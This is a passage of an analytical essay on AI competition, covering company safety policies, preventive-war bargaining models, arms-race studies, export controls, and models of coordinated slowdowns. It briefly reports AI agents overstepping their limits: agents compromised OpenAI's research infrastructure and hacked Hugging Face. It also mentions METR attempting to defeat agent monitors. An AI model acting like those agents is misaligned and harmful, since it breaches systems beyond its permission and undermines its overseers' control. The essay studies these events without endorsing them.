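A later version, in force since July 2026, includes a threshold based on the pace of progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by July, though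 it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low. A threshold is a weak restraint if the company does the measuring and a difference of 0.03 decides whether it applies.

Anthropic and Kaplan named rivals and rapid progress as reasons for changing a safety policy. This is better evidence than a series of release dates, but it is still a company's explanation of a decision that served its commercial interests. A clause that permits weaker safeguards also does not show that a company has weakened any.

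### Holding back

Companies also restricted access to some models, which is hard to explain if speed was all that mattered. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave the model to selected organisations first so that they could repair their systems. Google also describes a trusted-access programme for Gemini 4 Argon. A company loses customers when it restricts a release, but the loss is smaller if the model is expensive to run, and the company gets good publicity from having a model too dangerous to sell.

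On 20 July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. In August it found early evidence that one of these, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks, and moved work on the model to more secure systems.

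In the week after the August restrictions, computing power for Astra-type models fell by 59 per cent, but OpenAI increased computing power for other models by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the reduction. These figures imply that total computing use fell by only about 2 per cent. Restricting one model can therefore make that model safer without slowing a company's research by much. This makes such restrictions easier to accept, but less useful to anyone who hopes to slow the race as a whole.

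In the summer of 2025, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some external safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when unsure, which avoided errors but made them less useful. Because the models were already on sale, the tests could not delay their release. Also in August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

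AI companies have given outside testers access to more sensitive systems. METR has tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents, and has investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI also published a report on the break-in to its research infrastructure. Incident reports help competitors avoid the same mistakes, so a company that cared only about its lead would have reason to keep them private, unless it expected the news to leak or regulators to require disclosure.

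In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body for safety standards. OpenAI has since proposed that leading companies agree on shared safety principles and exchange safety research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September 2026 and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

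### Competition or easier engineering

Companies might release models more often even if they had no competitors. Reinforcement learning lets them improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, and AI agents now write much of the code. Investors want growth, and customers will pay for a small improvement now instead of waiting a year for a large one.

Releases that come close together are weak evidence that companies are responding to one another. If three companies each released a model every 80 days, independently, a given release would have about a 17 per cent chance of falling within three days of a rival's. Over five releases, a company would have about a 60 per cent chance of at least one such coincidence, which journalists might well report as a response.

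A rival's success changed what people at OpenAI worked on in late 2025. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and in early December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of projects such as advertising. The company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Gemini 3 could hardly have prompted OpenAI to build that model, which executives said had been in development for months, but it may have brought forward the launch.

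The dates above allow a rough check of the claim that faster progress caused the rivalry. OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, and it added its competitor clause in April 2025. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, and it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. These dates fit the claim, but Anthropic had already widened its exception for competitors in October 2024, a year before its own progress sped up, and Google adopted similar wording although its own measurements showed steady progress. Companies may respond to the pace of whichever company is ahead, or they may have copied each other's documents, but three companies are too few to rule out most explanations.

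A better comparison would use rival launches that came earlier or later than planned for unrelated reasons, such as a late chip delivery. Researchers could check whether a company cut its testing after a competitor launched unexpectedly early. They could also compare two kinds of product within the company over the same weeks, such as coding assistants, which have close rivals, and specialised scientific models, which have few. If testing times fell for both, the more likely cause would be easier engineering or pressure from investors. If they fell only for coding assistants, competition would be the more likely cause, although a rival's launch can also change what customers ask for.

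Nobody seems to have made this comparison. It would need the dates on which each model finished training, entered testing and went on sale, including models that a company delayed or abandoned. Companies rarely publish any of these dates except the sale date.

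## Fast shifts of power between states

A company that falls behind its rivals loses customers, but a state may have to accept whatever terms a stronger rival offers, and it can use its army to try to prevent this. There are two main explanations of how one state's growing strength can lead to war. One is that states misjudge each other's intentions. The other is that the balance of power shifts too quickly for them to bargain over it, so they fight even though they understand each other perfectly.

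### The security dilemma and the commitment problem

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to defend itself make another less secure. For example, a state might build missiles because it fears an invasion. Its neighbour cannot be sure the missiles are defensive, so it builds some too, which the first state takes as confirmation of its fear. Faster technological progress could make this worse by giving each side more new weapons to interpret and less time to learn what they are for.

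In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why sensible leaders fight at all, since war destroys things that both sides want. If one state would win a war 60 per cent of the time, the two could divide whatever they are disputing roughly 60 to 40 and avoid the destruction of a war. Fearon found two good reasons why they might fail to reach such a deal.

One reason states go to war is that leaders know things about their own strength that their rivals do not, and have reasons to bluff. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians realised. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not prove its strength by explaining its plan of attack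 without ruining the plan.

The other reason is the commitment problem, which is that a side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later. A rising state can promise to respect today's borders, but no court or police force will hold it to that promise in ten years. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it expects to have to accept a bad peace later, not because it expects an invasion. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, one meant to keep a rival from growing stronger.

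### Why the size of each step matters

Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 each year, such as the income from a disputed region. They value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The winner of a war takes the entire prize from then on, and fighting costs the declining state 1, a tenth of the stream.

With a 60 per cent chance of winning, the declining state values war at 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If its chance will fall to 50 per cent next year, war will then be worth only 4, and the rising state will offer it terms worth only 4. Even if the rising state gives up all of this year's prize now, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to the declining state. This is less than 5, so the declining state attacks.

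If the rising state would also lose 1 by fighting, it values war at 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. Both states would do better with a permanent split of 55 to 45, which would give the declining state 5.5 and the rising state 4.5. But next year the rising state could demand 60 per cent of the prize, and its rival would have nothing to gain by fighting over it. The declining state knows this, so it does not believe the rising state's promise to keep to the split.

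Now suppose that the declining state's chance of winning falls by the same ten percentage points, but over five years.

| Chance of winning this year | Value of war this year | Value of war next year | Most the rising state can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.32 |
| 58% | 4.8 | 4.6 | 5.14 |
| 56% | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.96 |
| 54% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.78 |
| 52% | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.60 |

The rising state can now make an acceptable offer every year, so the two never fight. A declining state with a 60 per cent chance of winning attacks only if that chance will fall by more than about 5.6 points in a single year. Its chance could fall to 20 per cent over twenty years without a war. Acceleration matters only when it pushes the yearly fall past the limit. If the falls were 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, the states would stay at peace for three years and fight in the fourth.

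The exact limit depends on who makes the offers. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) lets the declining state make them, so that state keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, war in his version takes a fall of about 17 points, and a fall of ten no longer causes one. The general rule is still that bargaining fails when the shift in one period is larger than what the states save by keeping the peace.

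The limit also depends on how much the rising state can pay at once. In the one-year case, the rising state is only 0.4 short, so it could buy peace by borrowing that amount against its future income, provided that lenders trusted it more than its rival did. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* examines how borrowing changes the incentive for preventive war.

Powell describes another route to war, in which arming becomes too expensive. Suppose two equal states split a prize into halves worth 5 each, and each spends 0.05 a year on weapons to deter the other. Peace is then worth 4.5 to each. War is worth 4, because the winner takes everything and no longer needs the weapons. If weapons became obsolete three times as fast and the cost rose to 0.15 a year, peace would be worth only 3.5, and both would prefer to fight. Faster progress can therefore cause a war even if the balance of power never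 changes.

### From faster technology to larger shifts

As with hackers and defenders, relative pace matters more than overall pace, so fast progress creates a commitment problem only if it is uneven. However, fast progress turns a given lead in time into a larger lead in strength. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, and one side is six months ahead. If technology improves by 10 per cent a year, the leader is about 5 per cent stronger and has a 51 per cent chance of winning. If technology improves tenfold a year, the same six months make the leader more than three times as strong, with a 76 per cent chance. A small lag that two states had tolerated for decades could become intolerable once progress sped up.

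This would not happen if the follower could also copy the leader more quickly, or if the technology had little effect on who would win a war. For example, a model that writes better software does not immediately give any state a better army.

### Tests of the theory

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested the commitment problem in a laboratory. A player representing the rising power made an offer, and the other player accepted it or fought. The rising power's chance of winning then increased, and the two bargained again. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself in advance. Communication and repeated meetings also made these wars less likely. These results support the theory, but the game had only one shift, so a smaller shift was also a slower one. It would take a longer game to show that people respond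 to the speed of decline rather than its total size.

Historical tests are harder because the theory is about what leaders expected. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a statistical model that predicts states' future power and used its predictions in place of leaders' expectations. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, another state was more likely to start a war against it. This is good evidence that states sometimes fight to stop a rival's rise, but weaker evidence about the effect of its pace, because a large expected rise may come suddenly or over many years.

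### Arms races and war

Researchers have been testing for longer whether arms races lead to war. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied serious disputes between great powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending, found how fast spending was growing before the dispute, and multiplied the two countries' growth rates together. A high product was supposed to mean both were arming quickly. According to his figures, 82 per cent of disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 4 per cent of the others.

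In *simple tests for arms races war* (2025), the political scientist Steven Miller reviews the argument that followed. Paul Diehl and other critics could not reproduce Wallace's measure. It also seemed to count one-sided build-ups as races, because it multiplied the two countries' rates of spending growth. Growth of 30 per cent and 3 per cent gives a product of 90, the same as growth of 10 and 9. Most of Wallace's wars came from the two world wars, which he had split into many separate pairs of countries. When Diehl corrected for these problems in 1983, the difference between disputes with and without an arms race was too small to rule out chance.

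Susan Sample tried to settle the debate in 1997 by pairing different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* reports a significant link between arms races and escalation in every pairing, and removing the contested cases from the world wars made little difference. Miller's test used newer data on confrontations between rivals and counted a confrontation as a war if at least 1,000 people died.

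| Study | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Disputes that followed an arms race were about three times as likely as other disputes to become wars in Sample's data, and more than twice as likely in Miller's. But roughly three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war, and 90 per cent of the wars in Miller's data had no arms race before them. Miller also warns that his measure of military build-ups is unfinished.

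These figures do not show that arms races cause wars. Two states that claim the same province have a reason to arm and to fight, and would probably do more of both even if the weapons did not make war more likely. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for research to establish whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. The data could also miss a benefit of arming, because they include only disputes that have already broken out, and an arms race might frighten two states into avoiding disputes altogether.

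These studies have a more basic limitation as evidence for the claim about technology, because they measured military build-ups, not how quickly weapons improved. They show only what tends to happen when rivals compete hard.

### Races in quality and races in quantity

In *Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results* (1958), Samuel Huntington distinguished races in quantity, where each side builds more of the same weapons, from races in quality, where each side tries to invent better ones. He argued that races in quality were less likely to end in war.

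One of his reasons was that, to keep winning a race in quantity, a state must spend more and more of its income on weapons, until its people want the race to end, by agreement or by force. In a race in quality, a state can replace old weapons with new ones and spend about as much as before. His other reason was that a race in quantity can produce a clear winner, whereas each important invention in a race in quality partly restarts the competition. For example, when Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made its own large fleet of older battleships nearly obsolete, and Germany could compete on more equal terms.

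The second reason applies to the commitment problem. In the example above, the declining state attacked because its chance of winning was certain to fall from 60 to 50 per cent. Suppose instead that next year's inventions are equally likely to reduce it to 50 per cent or raise it to 70. War next year is then worth 5 on average, and the rising state can offer up to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 now. The declining state has a good reason to wait, because it may make the next breakthrough itself.

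If Huntington was right, faster technological progress could make war less likely by replacing races in quantity with races in quality. The United States and the Soviet Union competed over the quality of their weapons for four decades without fighting each other directly. But this is only one case, and fear of nuclear war also restrained them. Under Powell's mechanism, faster progress could make war more likely if new weapons cost much more than those they replace. The *Dreadnought* case is mixed too, since more equal terms also encouraged Germany to compete harder.

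Huntington's argument depends on the state that is behind having another chance to take the lead. Competition in AI would resemble his races in quality if progress came through many inventions and the lead changed hands. But if the first state to build self-improving AI stayed ahead permanently, every other state would have a reason to act before that happened.

### What a lead in AI would be worth

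The danger that fast AI progress poses to relations between states depends largely on how much military power a lead in AI would bring. Rendall and colleagues point out that planes and missiles are easier to count than AI capabilities, which researchers measure imprecisely and often misjudge. Two governments could therefore both expect to win a war, as Russia's leaders and some of Japan's may have in 1904. One side might also have secretly hacked the other's military computers, so that the other's plans would no longer work.

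The greatest worry is that AI might overcome nuclear deterrence by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence nearly perfect. A state that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack while it still could. In Fearon's model of first strikes, no peaceful bargain holds if attacking first raises the chance of winning by more than both sides' combined costs of war. He doubted that this alone explained many wars, partly because the leaders of 1914 had already lived in peace with the same military technology. That reason for doubt would not apply if a decisive capability appeared within a few months.

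Thirty years later, Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear state. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that states could use countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If so, a state with much better AI would still risk nuclear retaliation, and fast progress in AI would hardly change what either side could gain from war. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack in a crisis.

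*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that Fearon's two mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before any state has built superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons, risking nuclear war to stop the other's research if it looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

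By contrast, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in *Racing Toward Clarity* (2025) that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her essay for the idea that AGI might reduce wars caused by misperception and miscalculation, because it may be less prone than people to emotion and errors of judgement. Faster development would bring that benefit sooner, and could shorten the period in which nobody knows who is ahead.

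This is a reasonable answer to the problem of bluffing and misjudgement, but it does not solve the commitment problem. In the example above, both states knew each other's strength exactly, and the declining one still attacked. If faster development makes the same shift of power happen in less time, it could remove bluffing and misjudgement as a cause of war but make the commitment problem worse. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might also help countries make binding commitments, which would address both problems. But states would need that ability before the balance of power shifted.

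### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that states keep rivals from gaining a dangerous lead in AI by threatening to sabotage their projects. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project, through cyberattacks if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary.

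The commitment problem helps explain why sabotage could work even if it only slows a rival. If sabotage reduced the one-year fall in the example from ten points to five, the rising state could offer 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, slightly more than war is worth. The two states could then stay at peace.

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project becomes less credible as progress speeds up. If a state needs four months to discover a project and prepare an attack on it, it cannot stop one that takes three. It may therefore decide to strike earlier, on weaker evidence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably disable a project, and an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Sabotage is itself a form of conflict, so even if it prevented a war, its regular use would still support the claim that fast progress intensifies conflict.

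### When slower progress is more dangerous

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argue that a slower takeoff could produce a more destructive rivalry. They think any AI with global goals would try to gain military power, even if its goals were benevolent, because rivals could otherwise stop it.

The number of such rivals depends on the speed of takeoff compared with the gap between projects. If 1,000 teams each succeeded at a random time within the same year, the second would typically follow the first by around eight hours. If the first AI could become overwhelmingly powerful in one hour, it would face no serious competitor. If it needed a month, dozens of others would have started before it finished. Turchin and Denkenberger expect these rivals to combine into two camps, much as smaller states did in the Cold War, and to invest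 in destructive weapons because neither camp could win by subtler means.

They acknowledge that most AI teams are not trying to build general intelligence, so the real gap would be longer than eight hours. With ten teams, it would be about five weeks. They also assume that an AI would seek power for itself or that its military owners would direct it to do so. Their conclusion is about conflict after takeoff begins, but the commitment problem also applies before then. A very fast takeoff might produce only one powerful AI, which would rule out war between AIs, but states that foresaw this would have the strongest reason to attack before the takeoff began.

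### Whether China and the United States want the same thing

The usual account of an AI arms race assumes that the United States and China both want to reach superintelligence first. There is good evidence that some Americans do. In 2024, a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI competition, found much less evidence that China wants to. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

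China's published plans emphasise adoption more. In August 2025 its government set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. If one country mainly wants superintelligence and the other mainly wants AI in its factories and offices, both could succeed. But a government may not publish all its aims, and productive factories also help a country fight.

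The export controls of late 2026 are better evidence that both governments care about their relative position. On 16 October, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

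The American rule is aimed more directly at slowing a rival. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in foreign data centres because they could not import them. Since 19 November, such chips have required a licence if a data centre uses them to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported in November that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it could no longer rent these chips at all.

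If a Chinese company is six months behind an American one and its progress slows to half the American pace, it will be twelve months behind after a year and eighteen months behind after two. The controls would then make China the declining state in the commitment problem, at least in AI. They could still make war less likely if they stopped China from gaining a decisive advantage of its own, or if China expected to catch up later with chips made at home.

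Taiwan makes this more dangerous because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would increase the chance that a crisis over Taiwan leads to war. A war could destroy the island's chip factories, which would hurt every country that depends on them. If China can no longer buy or rent the best chips, it has less to lose if the factories are destroyed, while the United States and its allies have more to lose.

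However, American policy has not consistently aimed at slowing China. The government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China with conditions. Chip companies want to sell to China, and some officials may prefer that Chinese companies depend on American hardware. The two governments are acting more like powerful rivals in a trade dispute than like governments convinced that whoever comes second will lose everything.

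### Smaller wars

A conflict that neither great power started might also draw them into war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that researchers have paid too little attention to civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, more than in any other year since records began in 1946. Outside powers supported opposing sides in several of them, and six foreign states were involved in Sudan alone.

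The paper estimates the risk of direct escalation by multiplying four quantities: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers join opposing sides, how often this leads to escalation, and how often attempts to calm the situation fail. It gives no figures for them, but invented ones show why the last is important. Suppose there are 60 conflicts a year, great powers join 10 per cent of them, and 5 per cent of these escalate. If diplomats fail to calm 10 per cent of those, there are 60 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.03 great-power wars a year, or about one every 33 years. If they fail 20 per cent of the time, the risk doubles, even though great powers join no more conflicts than before.

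AI could make diplomacy less likely to succeed by giving leaders less time to decide. Cold War proxy wars never became direct wars between the superpowers, which the paper attributes partly to leaders having hours to decide and reliable ways to talk to each other. The paper also predicts that smaller wars will speed up military competition in AI, as the war in Ukraine has done. Whether this makes a great-power war more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders.

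New military technology can also spread to non-state groups. Mexican drug cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cheap drones clearly changed how the cartels fought, but these figures do not show that the cartels fought more, since some drone attacks may have replaced attacks with guns and car bombs. According to the paper, the cartels have so far gained human skill from foreign wars rather than knowledge of AI.

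## How rivalry speeds up technology, and when rivals agree to slow down

Conflict can speed up technology, as it did with the drones in Ukraine. Rivals who fear each other spend more on research, which speeds up technological progress. Rivalry and the pace of progress can therefore rise together even if faster progress has no effect on rivalry.

Suppose two states each spend 100 units a year on research in calm decades and 400 in decades when they are quarrelling over a border. If progress grows with the square root of spending, technology improves by 10 points a year in the calm decades and 20 in the tense ones. A historian who plotted rivalry against progress would find that progress was twice as fast when rivalry was intense, although the border dispute caused both.

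### Military research and AI investment

The United States government spent about 0.7 per cent of national income on research and development in 1953 and about 1.9 per cent in 1964. Most of the money went to defence and, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, to space. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4 per cent in 1966.

The economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tested whether defence research spending speeds up technology in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019). Governments change their defence budgets mainly because of threats and politics, and seldom because an industry has promising ideas, so these changes can help separate cause from effect, as rainfall does in the African study of civil conflict. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, privately funded research rose by about 4.3 per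 cent, and the extra research raised productivity. This is better evidence that rivalry speeds up technology than most of the evidence that faster technological progress intensifies rivalry.

Military research budgets are still large. For 2026 the US Defense Department requested about $179 billion for research, development and testing. It also asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems.

AI companies are spending even more. Three of the largest investors gave these figures when they reported their results for 2025.

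| Company | Capital spending in 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $130 billion | about $200 billion |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | about $91 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | about $72 billion | $115–135 billion |

The three planned to increase their combined spending by more than 70 per cent in a year, based on the midpoint of each range. Most of the money was for data centres and chips, although Amazon's total included warehouses.

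Executives have said they fear falling behind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in 2024 that investing too little was a far greater risk than investing too much. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk. These remarks are consistent with an arms race, but a company might say the same if it just expected AI to be very profitable. Cloud companies also reported more demand for computing power than they could meet, which would give them a reason to build even without rivals.

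### Richardson's equations

Rivals who react to each other's spending do not always end up in a runaway race. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, worked out when they do. In his model, a side's spending changes each year for three reasons:

change in A's spending = a × B's spending − m × A's spending + g

Here a is how strongly A reacts to B, m is restraint, such as the burden of paying for weapons, and g is a standing grievance that would make A arm even if B had nothing. B follows the same rule. If the two sides are equal and a is smaller than m, their spending levels off at g/(m − a). The table sets g and m at 1.

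| Reaction (a) | Where spending settles | Time to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 years |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 years |
| 1.1 | Never, it keeps growing | – |

A slightly stronger reaction can make a big difference when a is close to m. It also makes the race take longer to settle, so someone who watched for only a few years could easily mistake the second row for the third.

Richardson applied the model to the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined military spending rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases were about £6 million, £10 million, £24 million and £50 million, consistent with a race where reaction exceeded restraint. But four increases are very little data, and many other models would fit them too.

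A runaway arms race can also reverse. Suppose a is 1.2, m is 1, and the two sides have some goodwill, so that g is −1. Spending then grows without limit if it starts above 5, but falls to zero if it starts below 5. A single agreement to cut spending from 6 to 4 would therefore lead to disarmament.

Faster technological progress could raise a, because a rival's new weapons make one's own obsolete sooner. It could also raise m, because replacing equipment more often is expensive. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and m from 1 to 1.1, spending settles at 3.3 instead of 2. If a rises only to 0.6 and m to 1.3, it settles at 1.4. We therefore can't use the model to determine whether faster progress intensifies rivalry without measuring both effects, and nobody seems to have done so for AI.

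Investors could restrain AI companies by refusing to fund them, but they showed little sign of doing so in 2026. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion, but also contained a warning that the company's technology could pose existential risks.

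If faster technological progress increases rivalry and rivalry speeds up progress, the two effects reinforce each other. Suppose a 10 per cent rise in the pace of progress increases rivalry by 5 per cent, and a 5 per cent rise in rivalry increases the pace by 2 per cent. An initial 10 per cent rise in pace then grows and levels off at 12.5 per cent. As in Richardson's model, feedback does not by itself make a race accelerate without limit.

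### Slowing down when rivals can hide their progress

Rivals can also choose to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told an interviewer he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already leading.

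*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, examines when two companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. The model assumes that research costs nothing and that a disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Either company can speed up or pause at any time. If one is ahead, it may wait for the other to catch up, after which both advance at the speed of safety research. Neither goes faster because each knows that doing so would set off a race.

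When the danger is moderate, either racing or restraint can last, so one company cannot end a race just by slowing down first. In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout, and in the model even this small loss is enough to stop a company from slowing down.

In a second version of the model, companies develop AI internally and reveal it only on release, after a fixed delay. A company that secretly speeds up then keeps whatever lead it has built by the time its rival notices.

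The paper's formula gives the longest delay at which restraint can still hold. As in the earlier example, suppose that each unit of progress raises a company's own profits by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and that safety research advances by 0.5 units a year. Suppose also that the risk of disaster beyond the safe level is 7 per cent a year and that companies discount future profits by 15 per cent a year.

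| Fastest possible progress in AI | Longest delay that restraint can survive |
|---|---|
| 1.0 unit a year | 4.7 years |
| 1.1 units a year | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 units a year | None |

The inputs are invented, so the pattern matters more than the number of years. If AI can advance just 10 per cent faster, the companies have to learn about each other's progress almost three times as quickly for restraint to hold. At 1.2 units a year, restraint fails if there is any delay. If the danger were high enough, restraint would hold whatever the delay, because no lead would be worth the risk.

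Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. In an early example, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, although Anthropic's redactions limited what rivals could learn. The model also assumes that AI is harmless until its release. This is too optimistic, because OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own research infrastructure, but correcting the assumption would make secret racing less attractive.

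*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a related model and reaches a slightly different conclusion about speed, that faster progress weakens an agreement to stop only when the rewards grow faster than the danger. In the model, a company that stops can never restart, and its rival notices only after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, both companies may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects its own stop to be noticed in time. In the paper's example, with its rates read as yearly, this can happen when the average delay exceeds 15 years. The limit falls to about 8 years if a year of progress raises a company's profits by 70 per cent instead of 50. But it stays the same if progress doubles in speed, so that the gains, the losses to the rival and the danger per year all double.

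Better monitoring can even do harm when companies barely trust each other, for example when each thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop at all.

- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, both can still stop on an agreed date, because waiting for proof would mean years of danger.
- If it takes less than about 7 months, one company can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow soon.
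- Between these limits, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops.

This gap disappears if each rival thinks there is at least a 12 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. The gap is therefore a reason to make monitoring fast, but only a weak reason to avoid monitoring.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers the companies' present models as well as AI far beyond human ability, because Trump ordered the federal government that same day to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

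The accord is one page long. Gan describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the results

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions that later laws might make the steps compulsory. Gan still described it as voluntary in November.

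The signatories disagree about how much they have achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord only "a start", according to *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (IANS, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. In November, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) encouraged company boards to oversee AI more actively. Smith, Link and colleagues wrote it for EY, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in audits.

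The accord sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, each company still gains as much as before by going faster, so the accord does not slow the race. Audits could make AI safer by leading companies to do more safety research, so Gan calculated what would happen if every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent.

| What the three companies in the model do | Chance of catastrophe |
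|---|---|
| Race with 5% of computing power on safety | 75% |
| Race with 25% on safety | 54% |
| Follow a common speed rule with 5% on safety | 6% |
| Follow a common speed rule with 25% on safety | 4% |

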